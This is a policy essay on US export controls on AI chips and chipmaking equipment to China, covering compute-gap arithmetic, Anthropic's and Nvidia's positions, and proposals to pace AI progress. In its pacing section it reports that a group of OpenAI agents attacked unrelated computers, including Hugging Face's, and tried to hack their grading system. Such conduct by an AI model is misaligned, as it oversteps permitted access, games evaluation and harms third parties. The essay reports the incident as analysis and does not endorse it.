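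Scaling laws also suggest that the gap in models would grow more slowly than the gap in chips. Each further improvement requires multiplying the compute, so if the ratio between the two countries' chip stocks grows exponentially, the delay in China's models grows by about the same amount each year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, and both countries start with the same number of chips, a complete one-year freeze would set China back about five months. A five-year freeze would set it back a little over two years, or less if it kept adding chips while it caught up.

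The rules themselves have not kept China's chips at a fixed level. The 2022 version, for instance, let Nvidia sell the H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best exportable chip with the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States in 2025. They found that the B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip allowed under the 2022 rules and 23.6 times that of the best allowed under the rules of January 2025. When the government approved the H200 that December, the ratio went back to 3.54. One licensing decision therefore cancelled a gap that would take almost four years to build up at Nvidia's average pace. (Both ratios flatter the B300 a little. It is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers, which raises its TPP by more than half, and many training runs need longer numbers.)

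Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a growing grey market, gaps in enforcement and more efficient methods have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

### Why chipmaking equipment comes first

A ban on chip sales limits what China can buy, but over a decade its capability depends mostly on what it can make. Supporters of this view therefore care most about chipmaking equipment. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) said that finished chips give China compute now, while chipmaking equipment gives it the ability to make advanced chips later. Allen (2025) also considers equipment controls the most important ones in his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

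The critical machines are those for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which print finer patterns than older machines, so designers can fit more transistors on a chip. SMIC ordered one in April 2018, according to Allen, but never received it. Miller thinks that SMIC would otherwise have bought many more and, with state money behind it, become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Western companies would then have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down their profits. Nobody can test this, but Huawei's record makes it more plausible. Huawei launched an AI chip made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2019, a year before Nvidia's first chip of that generation, so China had the design skill to compete.

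McGuire says that SMIC still cannot make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C is already among the most powerful chips made at that level. In December 2025 he estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. The ratio would then grow about 1.8-fold a year, faster than if Huawei's chips stopped improving and Nvidia's kept improving at their past rate. This is because Nvidia planned unusually large improvements, while Huawei's plans for 2026 showed chips with a lower TPP than the 910C. The forecast relies on company roadmaps, which often slip, but Feith put the ratio at five to eight in June 2026, so it had at least not fallen.

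### Capability now or leverage later

Sheehan treats the choice between denial and dependence as a trade-off between damaging China's capability now and keeping leverage for later.

Sales preserved leverage because chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve by working together and giving each other detailed feedback. A toolmaker that doesn't supply an advanced factory struggles to learn what is wrong with its machines. Before the controls, the best Chinese designers had their chips made in Taiwan and Chinese factories bought foreign machines whenever they could, so Chinese toolmakers had few good customers. These choices made sense for each company but kept the country dependent. A ban on sales removes the foreign option and pushes Chinese companies to work with each other.

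CNAS's *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) calls the October 2022 rules a bet that impairing Chinese technology was now worth more than keeping leverage. Sheehan explains how the Biden administration hoped to escape the trade-off. Chinese companies would start working together, but the restrictions on components and US persons would leave their toolmakers short of precision parts and their factories short of experienced people. Much chipmaking skill comes from decades of practice and cannot be learned from a manual. Before the rules, many American, Korean and Taiwanese engineers had taken well-paid jobs in China, much as foreign experience had once helped Taiwan. Sheehan had warned against the strategy and considered its effects over a decade deeply uncertain.

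The first results disappointed supporters of this view. Allen told The Wire China that officials had expected SMIC to close or sharply reduce its advanced production once it lost spare parts and servicing. Instead, in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip. SMIC had made such chips before the rules, but it had kept the factory running and kept improving. Allen blamed gaps in the controls. Korean companies still supplied parts, and distributors could divert them to forbidden factories. Chinese toolmakers also tried to buy directly from the foreign suppliers of American toolmakers. This failed where a supplier had an exclusive contract. Allen understood that the German optics company Zeiss had one with ASML for much of the optics in ASML's lithography machines.

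### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics say that the controls will defeat themselves by giving China a reason to build its own industry and a market to support it. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) was among the pieces that made this argument before the October rules came out. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that China has responded with a "whole-of-nation effort" and that controls will not hold back its innovation in the long run. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times makes the same case in *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, although it has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that the controls backfire.

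Supporters reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that China's main state fund for the chip industry dates from September 2014. The following year, the government announced Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in high technology, including chips. Feith lists industries that China came to dominate or supply for itself without comparable American controls, such as high-speed rail, batteries and drones. Allen adds that foreign business can build up Chinese rivals. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets over 95 per cent of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped to develop also serve its competitors.

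Allen's most striking case is Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory chipmaker. In 2019 it and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on removing American products from its supply chain, although no significant American controls applied to it yet. This shows that self-sufficiency efforts began before the 2022 rules, but not that they were unrelated to controls, because the company feared a ban like the one imposed on ZTE a year earlier. Allen accepts that the ZTE ban made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders and strengthened their drive for self-reliance, but he argues that wanting an industry does not make a country able to build one.

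In support, Allen cites a 2024 analysis by the research firm Bernstein, which found that China was likely to beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. He argues that technical and market complexity predicted progress better than the extent of the controls did. But the United States chose to restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, so slow progress there does not show how much the controls contributed.

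The reply about Beijing's intentions also does little to refute Sheehan's mechanism. The Chinese government had wanted a domestic industry for years, but Chinese companies kept buying better foreign products until the controls restricted what they could buy. Nvidia had nearly all of China's AI chip sales in 2022. In the first half of 2026 it held only 34 per cent of the data-centre market, with Huawei close behind in number of chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. American controls do not explain all of Nvidia's decline. Feith told the Senate that China had received no H200s by April 2026, months after Washington approved them, and thought that Chinese officials might be holding out for better chips or forcing developers to use Huawei's.

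Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment are advancing quickly in some areas but slowly in lithography. Bernstein expects their share of China's market for such equipment to rise from 28 per cent in 2026 to 52 per cent in 2028, according to the Vietnamese news report *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* (Soha). *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV. The initial target is about five a year, while ASML makes 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). No chipmaker has confirmed using the Chinese machines in production. A factory usually needs at least two years to bring an entirely new lithography machine into use, according to *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (Soha).

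Chinese EUV machines are further away. China has a prototype that produces EUV light but has not made any chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML has used 250-watt sources since 2018. The light source is also only one part of the machine, and the Swiss bank UBS does not expect Chinese EUV machines within the next decade.

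The critics are therefore probably right about much of the industry, where the controls have given Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have had. But in EUV lithography, the extra demand has not yet made up for the missing parts and experience. EUV is the technology that matters most for *d*, although Chinese factories can still get more out of older machines.

Allen also concludes from China's distrust that the worst policy is to threaten a cutoff while still selling China the tools it needs to prepare for one. He thinks American policy did this for years, especially under the first Trump administration. The alternatives are to sell China nearly everything and earn money for research, or to sell it almost nothing. If Chinese leaders expect to lose access whatever Washington says, renewed sales will not restore much of the old dependence.

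### How many years the gap needs

The effect of a freeze compounds slowly at first. If both sides started level, even a complete freeze would take about a year and a half to produce a twofold handicap and nearly three years to produce a fourfold one. DeepSeek trained a leading model despite a handicap of that size. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese developers needed two to four times as much compute for the same results because they had to use H800s instead of H100s. Commerce Secretary Raimondo seems to have had a long enough period in mind when she said that the government would have achieved much of its "grand vision" in "five or six years".

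The strategy also needs the gap to last until AI becomes transformative. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that it will. They point to Britain, which banned exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but failed to keep it from rivals in Europe and the United States. An EUV machine is far harder to copy than a loom, with hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers, but a country that learned to build one could catch up fast. If Chinese chips stopped improving for five years and then improved 2.5-fold a year, they would close the elevenfold gap in less than six more years.

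Wearing down China's capability therefore makes the most sense to someone who expects transformative AI to arrive after the gap has had at least several years to grow but before China can make the machines it lacks. When the Biden administration tightened the chip limits in October 2023, Allen suggested that officials may have thought they had more time to slow China down, and that ChatGPT might have convinced them the critical moment was much closer.

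## The view that advanced AI is near and the lead must be widened now

People who believe the critical moment is close want controls that limit what Chinese developers can train and run in the next two or three years, because a hardware gap that takes five years to grow would come too late. They worry less about what Chinese factories might achieve after that. Anthropic has argued for this in articles by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in testimony to the Senate and in a policy paper. In 2026 Amodei put more emphasis on a second purpose, arguing that a larger lead would let American companies slow down and make their models safer without falling behind China.

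### From short timelines to strict controls

The argument starts from forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage*, wrote that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and could then do work that takes people months or years, such as designing weapons. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and the article appeared two weeks before the second began. Later that month Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, wrote in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that it expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. Other heads of AI companies are less sure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave human-level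 AI a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

If advanced AI is near, the usual objection to the controls is much weaker. In February 2025 ChinaTalk asked Amodei about Nvidia's warning that bans create customers for Huawei. He agreed that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he thought policy should target the years up to 2030 at the latest, and he called a period as long as 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant". If advanced AI takes longer than he expects, the controls will have given Chinese chipmakers their customers, and the United States might face a self-sufficient rival by the time transformative AI arrives.

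Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that frontier AI requires energy, talent and compute, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he noted that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Washington can do little about Chinese power stations or universities, so Chhabra called access to chips and the tools to make them the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Someone who thinks talent matters as much as compute could still agree with him, since compute is the input that Washington can restrict.

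DeepSeek's success in January 2025 seemed to contradict this view, because the company had trained a strong model cheaply. Amodei replied that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because when a new method halves the cost of reaching a given level of capability, companies spend at least as much as before and train a smarter model. He guessed that the cost of a given level was falling about fourfold a year, and he thought DeepSeek was roughly on that trend, with a model that performed close to American ones seven to ten months older.

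DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei did not believe the controls were ever meant to stop purchases of that size. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that smugglers could hardly hide trade on that scale. He concluded that well-enforced controls would determine whether China could get millions of chips. If it could, both the United States and China would have such AI, and China might turn it to military use faster. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time.

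That temporary advantage might last because AI can help to build better AI. According to Anthropic, a company with more compute can run more experiments and find better training methods, and once models do much of the research, the company with the best models and the most chips improves fastest. Each month of lead also becomes worth more as AI speeds up research. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month lead covers as much improvement as a one-year lead did before.

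Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

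How far a lead would grow in this way is uncertain. In January 2025 Amodei said only that a durable advantage was possible, whereas Anthropic's 2026 paper treats it as the natural result of having more compute. But research does not speed up in proportion to compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, nine times the compute would make research about three times as fast.

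### Chhabra's criticism of the Biden administration

Chhabra told the senators that the Biden administration's actions had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to maintain and extend the American lead. His criticism carries weight because he had worked on the controls at the White House. He was most specific about chipmaking equipment, saying that the agreements with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had come too slowly to stop Chinese factories from stockpiling machines and had not gone far enough to keep up with the factories' ways around the rules.

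Much of the record supports him. Nvidia could sell the H800 for a year, the controls on memory came late, and the Diffusion Rule came at the last minute. For someone who expects transformative AI around the end of 2027, that year alone was about a fifth of the time available when the first rules came out. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2040 would find the same delay much less serious.

But Chhabra had taken the stricter side in the White House's disputes with Estevez and the Commerce Department, and his testimony partly continues that argument from outside government. Some of the delay was also hard to avoid, because the United States needed allies to restrict their own companies.

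He said the controls had meaningfully constrained Chinese AI, and that the important question was where the United States would be without them. He also asked the government to refuse sales of H200-class chips, and predicted that relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

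### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has made smuggling harder, closed off remote access through foreign data centres and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When American companies release much more capable models that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the United States has left these routes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and sells cheap models and data centres around the world.

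The target looks plausible on a simple calculation. At Amodei's figure of a fourfold fall in cost each year, a country with a ninth of its rival's compute would trail by about 19 months. Parrack puts the American advantage over China in compute at about nine to one nationally, but at only 3.5 to one between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart, which would mean a lead of about 11 months.

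The lead had not visibly grown by the time Anthropic set this target. Amodei had put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind in January 2025, and in May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic attributes the shortfall to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, so its scenario depends on these routes accounting for most of it. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was less immediately worried about Chinese companies renting chips abroad, because the United States could cut off their access at any moment. By May 2026, however, foreign data centres were among the first loopholes that Anthropic wanted closed.

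The paper leaves out two other possible outcomes. Chinese companies might stay close even if the United States tightens the controls. Or transformative AI might not arrive by 2028, in which case the lead would have to last longer and the growth of Chinese chipmaking, which Amodei set aside, would matter again.

Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies would release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. As evidence, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but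 they don't show that a larger American lead would make anyone more careful.

### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei had already argued in the ChinaTalk interview that a lead might make American developers more careful. The United States can stay ahead by accelerating, but that leaves less time for safety work. Export controls widen the gap by holding China back, so they don't use up that time. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making sure its models were safe and still be in front. He thought two years was the largest lead it could achieve, and admitted that the plan might not work.

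In September 2026, Amodei turned this idea into a proposal for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

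Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He argues that American companies can slow down in the second step only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. He therefore also asks Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

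In this plan, the lead is a budget of time. Suppose Chinese developers keep up their normal pace and American developers slow to a fraction *p* of it. A lead of *L* months then lasts:

Months until China draws level = *L* / (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to a slowdown to half speed. It also shows how much delay a quarter of the lead, Amodei's earlier example, would allow.

| American lead | Delay from spending a quarter of it | Time at half speed before China draws level |
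|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 months | 1 year |
| 12 months | 3 months | 2 years |
| 24 months | 6 months | 4 years |

Amodei hopes slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous. If China does not slow down, the delay cannot exceed the lead, so a delay that long would use up the whole 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to have by 2028, and the smaller lead of 2026 would not be enough. Export controls could therefore provide a few months for safety work, but a delay of a year or two would probably require China to slow down too.

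The calculation may be too strict, because it assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese companies rely on distillation as much as Anthropic says, they would have fewer advances to copy when American companies slowed down, and the lead would shrink more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and he still wants the United States to hold firm on export controls. The technology blogger Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit to itself. A two-week delay is small even compared with a lead of several months, so the company's first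 step hardly depends on wider controls.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei now argues the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, while backing three more bills to restrain China. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does.

### Whether the United States can already afford to slow down

Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and considers only the harm it might do to American security. He defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, for instance by capping the compute that companies use for research. He argues that the United States can accept this slowdown because its real advantage is in compute, which matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

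Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China puts half a unit into research, an American company could match that and leave the country with 8.5 units for other work, 17 times what China has left. Even if its models were no better than China's, the United States could run far more of them in the economy and to defend its computer networks. It could also use twice as much compute for research as China, keep extending its lead, and still have plenty left for safety and security.

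He adds that pacing may slow progress only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these delays. It would also give American companies time to protect their models and methods from theft. Without that protection, China could close much of the gap overnight.

The argument depends on how the two countries organise their compute. American companies compete with one another and would each need to match Chinese research, while Beijing might pool its chips in one project. Parrack also recognises that the controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. His case therefore supports keeping the controls, but it weakens the claim that the United States must widen its lead before it can slow down, because the country already has nine times China's compute and can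 start slowing down with that lead.

### How far ahead is far enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI and its regulation at the research organisation GovAI, heard several people in Washington say that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked them how far ahead the United States would need to be, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded that American policy implies a larger lead is always better.

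Amodei and Anthropic give numbers, but neither number is a point at which the United States should begin to slow down. Amodei's two years is an upper limit, and Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a target. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and the time it provides goes to setting rules and norms for AI.

Qian attributes the problem more to fear than to measurement. Evaluations over the previous year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, but people kept finding other reasons to think China was catching up. Some pointed to its electricity supply, though electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Others pointed to researchers returning from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If people raise the lead they consider safe with each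 new worry, they can always use "get ahead first" to argue against slowing down.

A lead of one or two years might also worry Beijing less than Anthropic supposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a gap of this size for the next decade and trying to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. According to the blog, Chinese leaders can accept the gap because they don't really believe AI will rapidly improve itself. Both countries could then be satisfied with the same gap because they expect different things to happen during it.

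Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. He also sees a contradiction in the argument. If AI becomes so powerful that industry, energy and alliances no longer matter much, it is unclear why the United States should expect to keep control of it.

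### Whether companies would spend a wider lead on racing

A lead makes it possible to slow down but does not require it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing AI development because the United States could not risk losing its lead, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On that reasoning, no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down. American companies also compete with one another for customers and investors, and a larger lead over China would not relieve that pressure. Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, which is why he wants legislation. Without such a law, wider controls could leave American companies freer to race each other.

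The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The newspaper argues that Amodei assumes this outcome, and that in the model it ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. But the model includes chip supply only through its effect on the gap in capability, so it is weak evidence against controls. It gives more support to sharing information about dangerous incidents with China, which the newspaper says takes up one sentence of Amodei's essay.

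### Beijing's response and Anthropic's interests

Chinese officials treated the September essay as a plan to hold their country back. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who pointed out that Amodei wants China to cooperate in pacing AI development while he openly tries to widen the American lead.

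This is a serious problem for a plan whose last step requires China's agreement. Amodei answered in 2025 that the United States would negotiate better from strength, and that only compelling evidence of a common danger would persuade both countries to slow down. Hostile statements did not prevent all cooperation, and by November he was praising the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Beijing would concede much less by agreeing to a hotline than by slowing its own developers while the United States withholds chips from them.

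Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing made this point about Chinese open models, which customers can download and run themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public and winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026), a partisan opinion piece in Newsmax, argues that export limits may also make scarce chips cheaper for large American AI companies.

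This is a good reason to check Anthropic's estimates of distillation and of the lead against other evidence, though it doesn't prove the argument wrong. Chhabra answers that the company put national security ahead of near-term profit in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. That decision did turn away customers, but chip controls don't require Anthropic to do so. Nvidia, which argues for selling the chips, would earn revenue from the sales.

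## The view that selling chips or using other tools serves better

Nvidia and several officials in the second Trump administration consider chip sales to China good for the United States. They expect Chinese customers to help pay for American research and to keep building their AI on American products. The strict controls that Anthropic wants would end this trade. Other critics of the controls think withholding chips is a poor way to influence who leads in AI or how safely countries develop it, though they have no particular wish to sell chips to China.

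### The case for continued sales

ITIF, a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, makes the economic argument for selling chips to China in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*. Chipmakers must invest heavily before they sell anything, so a company with a larger market has lower costs per chip and more money for research. Sales to China therefore help American companies stay ahead, and they take customers from Chinese chipmakers, which need the same scale to compete abroad. ITIF does not expect China to depend on American chips forever, but it thinks sales can prolong that dependence.

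Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts more weight on software. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it is a mistake not to have them build on American technology. Models built on Nvidia's platform run best on Nvidia's chips, so anyone who adopts those models has a reason to buy the same chips. Many Chinese models are open, so this preference can spread to other countries. In *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), a clip from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's next model ran best on Huawei's chips. As a warning, he cited telecommunications equipment, where American exports collapsed after Huawei's rise.

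Officials gave similar reasons for approving the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who succeeded Estevez at the Commerce Department, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* adds that officials seem to have concluded that selling this chip while withholding newer ones could slow China's push to make its own chips.

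ITIF criticises both administrations, arguing that Biden's officials kept adding to the list of restricted chips and that Trump's have not decided what they want to restrict. It would ban all chip sales to organisations that threaten national security, and let other Chinese companies order each new chip 6 or 12 months after its release. At Nvidia's average pace of improvement, the best chips would then be about 1.3 or 1.6 times as fast as those China could order. The gap would stay at about that size, as under the old sliding scale. ITIF's plan would therefore mostly stop denying China advanced chips in return for market share.

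### How much the lost sales matter

Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, a study for ITIF, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year. This worst case covers chips of every kind. Long estimates that companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion, or 12 per cent of the American loss. For chips in general, a ban would therefore mostly help the companies of American allies. AI chips are probably different, because the foreign direct product rule stops most allied companies from filling the gap and Huawei already sells an alternative.

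CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017, and found no substantial evidence that the controls have harmed innovation so far. The boom in AI spending may have hidden some losses, but it also weakens the argument for selling to China. China once provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*, but as long as customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can make, it can sell them the chips it cannot sell in China.

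Huang says that the controls have already handed the Chinese market to Huawei. He told an audience in October 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and Business Standard reported the same claim in May 2026. But *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by Baptista and Pan, cites IDC figures showing that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier but still more than Huawei's 572,000. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included smuggled chips. Huawei's growth supports Huang's point better than his claim about Nvidia's share does, since Huawei had shipped only a little over half as many chips a year earlier.

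Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang makes conflicting arguments. Huang argued that China has all the chipmaking capacity it needs and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also argued that Nvidia's chips are much better and that the United States would lose too much by giving up the market. These claims are consistent only if the extra compute would help China a little and the habit of using American software would last for years. Chinese companies act as if the compute matters more than that. When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

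Nvidia also has a commercial interest, so Huang's claims, like Anthropic's estimates, need checking against other figures. Huang had estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, and he called giving it up "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported.

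### The argument that superintelligence is not near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended the H200 decision in February 2026 by linking it to AI timelines. Brookings, another Washington think tank, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The strictest chip controls are worth their cost only if superintelligence is near. A delay of a few years would then let American companies reach it first and give the United States a permanent advantage.
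2. Progress in AI has levelled off, so superintelligence is not near.
3. Strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs.
4. The United States should therefore loosen the controls.

Later events contradict the second premise's claim that progress had levelled off. Brookings wrote that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that leading models had become hard to tell apart. Less than three months later, Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, and by September Amodei thought AI was advancing much faster than before. These events remove Brookings's main evidence that superintelligence is not near, though they do not prove that it is.

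The first premise also needs more support than Brookings gives it. It argues that a chip blockade might have made sense *if* superintelligence was close and required chips that only the United States had. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that a blockade makes sense *only if* both conditions hold. Someone who wants to weaken the Chinese military over ten years can support strict controls without expecting superintelligence.

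Someone who accepts the first premise but now expects superintelligence soon no longer has this reason to loosen the controls and may want to tighten them. Brookings itself cites a Foreign Affairs article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who would tighten controls at every layer of the supply chain "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable.

Brookings also argues that, regardless of timelines, the controls don't work well. DeepSeek and Alibaba built strong open models despite them, and the Chinese company Zhipu released a model relying entirely on Chinese chips that Brookings considers similar to American ones at coding. If other developers could do the same, the controls would achieve little even in a short race. But many of them apparently still prefer American hardware. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open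 models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

### How Beijing treated the H200 offer

Selling American chips to China can keep it dependent on them only if Chinese companies buy them. After Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted. They considered making imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware. They reportedly also told companies not to buy H200s unless absolutely necessary, and the American government's demand for 25 per cent of the revenue added to China's reluctance, according to Outlook Business' *China Tears Down Its Wall on Nvidia's H200 AI Chips*.

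In March 2026 Beijing seemed to relent, and Huang announced that Nvidia had received orders and would restart production. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had arrived. Business Standard reported that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told senators in April that the Chinese government was blocking purchases to keep investment focused on its own industry.

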